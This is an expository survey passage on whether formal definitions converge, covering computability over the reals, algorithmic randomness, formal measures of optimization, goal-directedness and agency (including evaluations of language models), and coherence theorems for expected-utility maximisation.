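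A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can test whether a real number x is at least 0 in one instruction, but no machine in the bit model can do it for every x. Suppose x is 0 and every approximation the machine receives is also 0. It must output "yes" after receiving finitely many approximations. If the most precise of them was guaranteed to be within 2⁻⁵⁰ of x, the same approximations would be valid for x = −2⁻⁵¹, so the machine would wrongly output "yes" for that number. The same reasoning applies to any function whose value jumps, so every function computable in the bit model is continuous.

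With the exponential function the two models change places. It has the series

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ...

Suppose we want eˣ to within 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, for some x between −1 and 1. By Braverman and Cook's estimates, a machine in the bit model can read x to within 2⁻¹⁴ and add the first eleven terms of the series for eˣ. Dropping the remaining terms adds an error of less than 2⁻¹¹, and the inexact x and the rounding each add less than 2⁻¹², so the total error stays below 2⁻¹⁰.

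A Blum-Shub-Smale machine could add the same eleven terms, but its model requires the exact value of eˣ, which no program can compute for every real x. Any run that stops has used finitely many arithmetical operations, so its output is one polynomial in x divided by another. Different inputs can lead to different runs, but a program has only countably many runs, and the inputs that lead to any one of them make up finitely many points and intervals. Countably many points do not fill the real line, so a whole interval of inputs must lead to the same run. On that interval eˣ would equal a quotient of polynomials. The two would then be equal everywhere, which is impossible because eˣ grows faster than every such quotient. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) points out that the square root is not computable in this model either.

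Exact storage also lets these machines do things that no clerk can. A program may contain any real constant, such as d, the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every n that codes a solvable Diophantine equation. Braverman and Cook use d as an example of a number that no Turing machine can approximate to any desired precision. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine with d in its program could extract the base-4 digits of d by multiplying, comparing and subtracting, and so decide which equations have solutions.

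Both models are useful. The exact model is convenient for stating Newton's method and for counting arithmetical operations, but in it the graph of y = eˣ is undecidable, although any computer can draw it. In the bit model the graph is computable, as it should be, but the step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, is not, though few people would call it difficult. Braverman and Cook mention that the step function can be readmitted by counting a function as computable if a program can plot its graph.

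Algebraic models can be made to agree with bit models by changing their basic operations. A 2006 post to the mailing list Foundations of Mathematics, *computing over the reals*, describes joint work with John Tucker on algebraic models whose basic operations are all continuous, which rules out exact comparison. Under broad conditions, these models are equivalent to bit models.

Ng, Tavana and Yang (2020), in *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers*, combined exact comparison with the power of the bit model. Their class of functions starts from a universal function for Type-2 computation and an exact test for zero, and it is closed under composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search. It contains the exponential function, and because x ≥ 0 exactly when |x| − x = 0, it also contains the test for x ≥ 0 that the bit model lacks. They also defined a type of machine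 with the same power and proved a normal form theorem in the style of Kleene's. So their two definitions agree with each other, but they define a third class, different from those of the two earlier models.

### Randomness

A fair coin gives every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s the same probability, zero, yet some sequences look random and others do not. Suppose that every second digit of a sequence is 0 and that a coin determines the rest. There are three ways to say why the whole sequence isn't random, and each leads to a general definition:

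- The sequence is not typical. Its first 2n digits have zeros in n fixed places, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a test as a computable series of sets of sequences, each the set of all continuations of strings that a program lists, in which the set numbered i has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set, and it is random if it fails no test.
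- The sequence is compressible. A program can print the first 2n digits from little more than n digits of data. A sequence is random if, for some constant c, every program that prints its first n digits has at least n − c digits itself.
- The sequence is predictable. A gambler who stakes everything on 0 at every second toss has 2ⁿ times her original money after 2n tosses. A sequence is random if no betting strategy of a certain kind makes a gambler's capital grow without limit.

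*Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) recounts how Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in the early 1970s that the same sequences are random under all three definitions. Betting strategies can be turned into tests. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has a chance of at most 2⁻ⁱ of ever reaching more than 2ⁱ units. So the sets of sequences on which she passes 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on form a test, and any sequence on which her money grows without limit fails it.

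The definition by compression had to be adjusted before it agreed with the other two. Martin-Löf had found that no infinite sequence is incompressible under the ordinary measure of program length, because for infinitely many n, the shortest program for the first n digits is shorter than n by at least log n. Levin and Gregory Chaitin introduced a measure under which no program may be the beginning of another, and the definition works with that measure. The agreement is therefore slightly less striking than it looks, since the obvious version of one of the three ideas had failed.

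This was enough for some people to claim that the class captures the true notion of randomness. *Randomness* (2015) calls this claim the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis and says that, as with the Church-Turing thesis, mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

Schnorr himself disagreed, because the theorem allows betting strategies whose capital a computer can only approximate from below. The computer may keep raising its estimate forever without anyone knowing how close it is, so a gambler could not use such a strategy to decide how much to bet. He required the capital to be computable instead, and logicians call the sequences that defeat every such strategy computably random. He also objected that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for her to notice. If a strategy must also win at some computable rate to succeed, fewer strategies succeed, and the sequences that defeat them all are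 called Schnorr random. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds.

Both new classes can be defined in several ways. Schnorr proved that his class results from Martin-Löf's tests if the set numbered i must have a probability of exactly 2⁻ⁱ, and in 2004 Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths characterised it by compression. Computable randomness can also be defined by tests or by compression. In 1981 Stuart Kurtz defined an infinite series of increasingly strict notions that begins with Martin-Löf's. Ten years later Steven Kautz proved that the definitions by tests, compression and betting agree at every level. The second level, for example, results from giving the tests, the programs and the gambler access to a complete list of the machines that halt.

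This considerably weakens the argument from convergence. If the threefold agreement showed that Martin-Löf's class is the correct one, the same reasoning would favour Schnorr's class and every level of Kurtz's series, and they cannot all be correct. The theorems establish that typicality, incompressibility and unpredictability match when all three are defined with suitable computing resources, but they do not determine how much to allow. Franklin and Porter observe that changing a technical detail in Martin-Löf's definition often changes the class. Computability is much less sensitive to such changes.

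Intuition does not settle the matter either. Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's definition excluded too many sequences, but there are also reasons to think it admits too many. It admits, for example, the sequence of digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. Anyone with these digits could solve the halting problem, though one might expect random digits to contain no useful information.

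In *On analogues of the Church–Turing thesis in algorithmic randomness*, Porter (2016) rejects every such thesis in the literature. He also rejects the assumption behind them, that a definition of randomness should capture an intuitive conception. He would judge a definition by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". For example, Henri Lebesgue proved that a nondecreasing function has a derivative almost everywhere, meaning at all points outside a set of probability zero. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that the points where every computable nondecreasing function has a derivative are exactly the numbers with computably random digits. For computable functions of bounded variation, whose total rise and fall is finite, the corresponding points are the Martin-Löf random numbers. Different theorems call for different definitions, so on Porter's view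 there is no reason to expect a single best definition.

Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, also thinks consensus is unlikely. She compares Martin-Löf's class with its rivals on three desirable properties of random sequences and finds that it does not necessarily do better. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, considers the criticisms of Martin-Löf randomness inconclusive but also recommends accepting more than one notion of randomness.

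### Higher types, algorithms and concurrency

A function of higher type takes other functions as inputs, as integration does. John Longley and Dag Normann's book *Higher-Order Computability* (2015) covers several notions of computability for such functions. These notions differ partly because people disagree about which inputs to allow. For example, Kleene described a computable tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s. Some infinite sequences stay in the tree forever, but no computable sequence does. A program can read a sequence digit by digit and report the place where it leaves the tree. This program computes a total function, one defined on every allowed input, if only computable sequences are allowed, but it sometimes runs forever if all sequences are. Still, Longley observed in 2007 that for total functions, a wide range of approaches leads to only a handful of different classes.

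Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich asked in 2009 when two programs express the same algorithm, and argued that no precise relation between programs gives the answer. For example, Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of 1,000 and 3 has one version that subtracts 3 from 1,000 repeatedly, 333 times, and another that divides once and keeps the remainder. A historian might call them the same algorithm, while a programmer who cares about speed would not. But the programmer may change her mind if the second program divides by repeated subtraction. Dershowitz and Gurevich had just derived a version of Church's thesis from axioms, but although it is settled which functions programs can compute, there is no settled answer to when two programs compute a function in the same way.

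Concurrency theory studies systems whose parts run side by side and communicate. Samson Abramsky summed up its state in the title of a 2006 essay, *What are the fundamental structures of concurrency? We still don't know!* Even the question of when two systems behave alike has many answers. Suppose one vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another takes a coin and makes the choice itself. Both allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are equivalent if behaviour consists of possible sequences of events. They differ if behaviour also includes the choices open to the customer after inserting the coin. In a 2001 survey, Rob van Glabbeek distinguished fifteen notions of equivalence for a fairly simple class of processes.

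### Conditions that favour agreement

Five conditions seem to make convergence more likely. They are hypotheses at best, because they come from eight cases, only one of which was a complete success, and it is easy to find patterns when the outcomes are already known.

1. The definitions apply to the same type of object. Gödel's equations, Church's terms and Turing's machines all define functions on the natural numbers. With real numbers, one side computes with exact values and the other with approximations, and at higher types the dispute is about which inputs exist.
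2. Each formalism can imitate the basic steps of the others cheaply. A Turing machine can carry out a substitution in a lambda term in finitely many steps. No finite number of approximations can replace an exact comparison of two real numbers.
3. Diagonal arguments do not lead outside the class. They do not for the partial recursive functions, but any particular language for definitions or system of proof invites an extension.
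4. People agree on the clear cases in advance. Everyone accepted that addition and Euclid's method were calculable by rote. For randomness nearly all the clear cases are negative, because a sequence that somebody can specify is suspect for that very reason, and Ω shows how doubtful even a good positive candidate can be.
5. An important problem requires the definition. Chen points out that the definitions of computability had a common goal and that both Hilbert's tenth problem and the Entscheidungsproblem depended on reaching it. The early definitions of randomness had such a purpose too, which was to provide a foundation for probability theory, but Franklin and Porter note that later work has drifted away from it.

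Some of these conditions can hold without the definitions agreeing. All the definitions of randomness concern infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and one can convert a test into a betting strategy quite easily, but the definitions still pick out many different classes of random sequences. Definitions can also converge when some of the conditions are missing. Chen cites the weakly compact cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number with many equivalent definitions from different parts of logic and set theory. Akihiro Kanamori and Magidor took these equivalences as "good evidence for the naturalness and efficacy of the concept", although nobody had started with an informal idea of weak compactness or a list of clear examples. Clear examples may therefore matter less for whether definitions agree than for whether they agree on the concept people were asking about.

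## Formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency

The definitions of computability all describe functions on the natural numbers, but formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency have no such common object. Since 2008, researchers have written separate definitions for single outcomes, physical systems, records of behaviour, policies and variables in causal models. Each of these definitions also leaves some choices to an observer, such as which goals to consider or where the system ends.

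### Optimization power

A good outcome suggests that something was optimizing for it if chance would rarely have produced anything as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this idea into a number. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by preference and counts those that are at least as good as the outcome x that occurred. The optimization power of x, in bits, is

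OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as x, the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. For example, ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. If someone wants as many switches on as possible, turning on all ten scores 10 bits. Turning on nine scores 6.5 bits, because 11 settings are at least as good (the ten with one switch off and the one with none off). Turning on five scores only 0.7 bits, because 638 settings are at least as good.

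This calculation treats all settings as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an online essay, replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody intervenes. The choice of default can change the score a lot. If each switch is on with probability 0.9 by default, all ten are on with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the same outcome scores 1.5 bits instead of 10. One commenter on the essay thought finding the right default was "the entire problem".

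The observer also has to supply the ranking, which doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The essay discusses a version based on utilities, measured upward from the worst outcome, but that score changes if someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening. None of these versions measures effort, so someone who flips switches at random until all ten are on gets the same 10 bits as someone who sets them correctly at once.

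An observer who ranks the outcomes after seeing the result can find optimization anywhere. Thirty coin tosses always produce some string of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that attributing a goal shorten the description of what happens. Stating that a mind wanted this string takes as many bits as stating the string itself, so it shortens nothing. There must also be no simpler description without goals. For example, if a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than one that gives the coin a goal.

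### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimization without a separate optimizer whose preferences supply the ranking. An optimizing system contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. It tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if disturbed on the way. Dynamical systems theorists call such a target an attractor.

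Flint's main example is a short program that computes √2. It keeps an estimate x, calculates the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next estimate is 2.916, but the program still ends at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way.

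The basin doesn't include every starting number, although Flint writes that any will do. Starting at −1 leads to −√2. Starting at 0, the estimate stays at 0 because the slope there is 0. Starting at 100, the next estimate is about −3,899, and later ones are even farther away. The same program has a larger basin if the observer also accepts −√2 as a target.

The definition covers physical systems in the same way. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. A team of builders with a blueprint and materials will finish the house even if someone removes a few walls overnight. A satellite doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge. Billiard balls don't meet it either, because moving one during a shot changes where all the others stop.

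Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects:

- Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.
- Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has two clear parts, but a growing tree does not.
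- Retargetability is the ease with which a tiny change gives the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can send the robot's vase somewhere else, while no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place.

A tree is therefore an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Flint gives no formula for these properties and no threshold for how small the target set must be. The observer has to decide what belongs to the system, which variables describe it, which configurations are targets and which disturbances count.

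### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we rely on its intended function, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, we may attribute goals and beliefs to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

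*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The go program AlphaGo has a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its play.

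Whether the stance applies depends on how useful it is to an observer, so a formal version must compare goal-based predictions with some alternative. Orseau and colleagues compare them with predictions from mechanical rules, and MacDermott and colleagues compare them with chance.

### Agents and devices

The definition by Orseau and colleagues applies to a record of a system's inputs and outputs. It gives the probability that an agent produced the outputs:

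P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals. D is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over possible rules for reacting to inputs. The formula is Bayes' rule, with agent and device equally likely before any actions are observed.

Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle that moves through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to the type of square in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step toward it, with some error rate. The experimenters chose the triangle's movements themselves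 and calculated the probabilities. In the table, a smaller number means a better fit.

| Movement | −ln A (agent) | −ln D (device) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | 0.00 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | 1.00 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 72.04 | 83.53 | 1.00 |
| Turning at every wall | 45.55 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | 0.08 |
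| Heading for one balloon, then another | 30.30 | 64.49 | 1.00 |

For the straight path, the two numbers differ by 6.85, so the agent explanation makes the path e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable as the device explanation does. The probability of an agent is then about 940/941. Both explanations fit the random walk badly, but the formula still has to divide the probability between them.

The last row depends on the extra assumption that agents occasionally change their goals. Without it, −ln A rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the same movement is attributed to a device. The result for the wall-following triangle also depends on the list of goals, since avoiding walls was not on it.

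An observer thus has to supply the possible goals, the possible device rules, the weights of both and a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues considered a more general option, which allows every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a general planning procedure, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer by at most a fixed amount. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but if the penalty covers devices' computing time and not agents' planning time, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by counting their length twice.

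### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues defined maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy pursues a given utility function than by treating all actions as equally likely.

To calculate it, one needs to know what a goal predicts. Predicting perfect choices would be too strict, because a clumsy agent can still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every possible level of success and, for each one, take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, it gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the expected utility of the action. The number β stands for how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows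 the best action becomes almost certain. For a decision with n options,

MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(action)] − ln(1/n)

Here p_β is the model's probability for an action, and E is the average over what the policy actually does. When there are several decisions, one adds up their terms before choosing β.

Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time, with utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

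1. The model predicts that the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. Predictions are best when this equals the true frequency, 0.8. Then e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = ln 2.
3. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50.
4. A prediction of 50% for each direction gives ln 0.5 = −0.69.
5. The difference is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

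The score is measured in nats, the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the model's prediction approaches certainty as β grows. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a policy a negative score instead.

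The units of utility do not affect the score. Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make the goal seem to predict the perfect mouse better, because the average logarithm would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. The score is 0 for any utility that the decision cannot affect.

If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested both scores in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, both scores fell toward 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the specified goal fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of pursuing that goal. The score over all utility functions stayed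 high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and behaved as if only those squares were goals.

A system's MEG score depends most on the choice of variables. If the utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because an observer can always invent the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system is steering, so they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. The score also depends on the situations a policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

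### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Doing the right thing by accident is therefore not enough. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is a poor candidate for an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

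Their example is another mouse, this one on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and cannot see the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Choosing left would be better if the cheese were usually on the left instead, or if the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way. A mouse that learns of either change and switches to the left passes the test.

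The formal version pairs each ordinary variable in a causal model with a second one that represents the mechanism behind it. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the cheese's location is the probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and observes whether the decision rule changes too.

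Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location cannot depend on later effects. But this response should disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to the mechanism of another variable regardless of that other variable's later effects, and the other variable is then a utility.

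Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that agents maximise expected utility after every change. Another is that experimenters can set each mechanism to any rule they like and that the agents know about the change. Real mice would learn about such changes only through repeated trials.

This definition classifies a system as either an agent or not, and the answer depends on how much of the system's history one includes. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different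 environment, but the finished policy generally no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. An observer must also choose the variables and decide which of them are mechanisms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on this one and calls the property "functional agency", to distinguish it from the more demanding notions that people apply to humans.

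### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have also measured goal-directedness in large language models, where a weak performance may come from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Tom Everitt had also worked on MEG and on the causal definition of agents. The new measure is

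GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose random choices produce block towers that average 15 cm, a model's towers average 17 cm, and the model could average 18 cm by using its abilities fully. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as it can.

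The experiments took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. There were four tasks:

- building the highest possible tower from two blocks
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers, so that the lower one is as high as possible
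- choosing and building two such towers while 20% of actions go wrong and a passage from Wikipedia appears 20% of the time as a distraction
- building two such towers without knowing the heights in advance

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested its abilities separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to measure one block's height and recorded its errors. They then added errors from this record to the true heights of a set of blocks and selected the two that seemed tallest. They repeated this ten thousand times to estimate the average height of the tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it could.

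They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block in the experiment could be.

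The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the towers, so its score was lower. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores measure a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt its results. Long conversations don't seem to explain the drop in performance on larger tasks, because the Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they did the full task.

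*GDM paper*, a short online review, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, and calls the measure mostly saturated. These tasks therefore leave little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. The review also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. They measured only commitment to the goal in the prompt, so a model that takes few readings because its training rewarded short answers may be pursuing another goal effectively.

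In a 2026 study that also looked inside the model, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through grids while seeing the whole map. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress.

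Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually put the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the right goal using a mistaken map of the grid. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since there are only four possible moves. There is also no firm evidence that the reconstructed maps guide the model's behaviour. In preliminary experiments, replacing internal activity at a single layer did not affect the model's choices, but intervening at all layers at once did.

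## Coherence theorems and the claim that rational agency has already converged

Researchers measure goal-directedness in many ways, but they usually describe an ideal agent as one that maximises expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers reached this formula from several starting points. Some people in AI safety conclude from this that definitions of rational agency have already converged, as definitions of computability did in 1936.

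### Four theorems about rational choice

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. They stated axioms about its preferences, usually listed today as four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
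- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One can find the utilities by offering the agent gambles. Suppose cake has utility 1 for the agent and fruit has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between ice cream and a gamble with a 70% chance of cake and a 30% chance of fruit, ice cream has utility 0.7.

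In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy his axioms, without assuming known probabilities. In his theorem, the agent ranks acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If the agent would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it stays dry, it considers rain more likely.

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti treated degrees of belief as prices for bets. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, and so will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for one that pays $1 on tails. Buying both costs $1.30, but only one ticket can pay, so the buyer loses $0.30 however the coin lands. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that prices allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the rules of probability.

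Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, also from the 1940s, is about policies for acting under uncertainty. Suppose a farmer can plant rice, which earns 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or millet, which earns 0 and 10, or a mixed crop, which earns 4 either way. Tossing a coin between rice and millet earns 5 on average in both kinds of year, so it dominates the mixed crop. The mixed crop is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of a wet year, because rice or millet always averages at least 5. If the mixed crop earned 6, nothing would dominate it, and it would be best when both kinds of year were equally likely. With finitely many actions and circumstances, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

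### Money pumps and Yudkowsky's argument

Money-pump arguments are meant to show what an agent can lose by violating the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which do not mention losses. Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and will pay one coin to trade a slice for one they prefer. They start with a mushroom slice and 30 coins.

| Trades made | Slice | Coins left |
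|---|---|---|
| 0 | mushroom | 30 |
| 1 | pineapple | 29 |
| 2 | onion | 28 |
| 3 | mushroom | 27 |
| 30 | mushroom | 0 |

If the person had refused every trade, they would still have the same slice and all 30 coins. The pump works only under certain assumptions, some of which appear in a discussion of *A confusion about preference orderings*. The person must still want the next slice after paying for it, and earlier trades must not affect what they want now.

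Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) presents this example as one of many related ones. In another, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but refuses to pay $100,000 for a machine that saves three, he could save more lives with less money. Apart from complications with large purchases, he avoids such waste only if his choices fit some consistent price per life, even if he has never thought of one.

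Yudkowsky describes these results as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", which is expected utility, and argues that none of its competitors has a comparable family of theorems. His argument is close to Church's remark that the agreement of two very different definitions added to his reasons for accepting them. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and names Wald's theorem as the real argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities.

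Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, describes how people use this argument to predict AI behaviour. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Highly capable AI systems would avoid such losses, so we should expect them to behave as if they maximise expected utility.

### How much the theorems have in common

The theorems partly share a history. Savage combined de Finetti's account of probability with von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of utility, so his theorem is weak evidence of independent convergence. But the others began with different problems, von Neumann and Morgenstern with games, de Finetti with the meaning of probability, and Wald with statistics. Computability also had only a few separate starting points.

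All four theorems assume completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options on a single scale, so their assumptions overlap more than their histories do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern and Savage make this an axiom, and Wald assigns every result a number. De Finetti's agent has to name one price at which it will both buy and sell a bet. Yudkowsky admits that newcomers would find this requirement questionable. Someone who buys tickets on heads or tails for $0.40 and sells them for $0.60 is safe from a Dutch book but has no single probability for heads. If completeness is a mistake, all four theorems share the kind of systematic error that Kreisel worried about.

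The theorems also start from different information and reach different conclusions:

| Theorem | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | known probabilities and preferences between lotteries | utilities |
| Savage | preferences between acts | utilities and probabilities |
| de Finetti | prices for bets | probabilities |
| Wald | utilities for each action and circumstance | probabilities |

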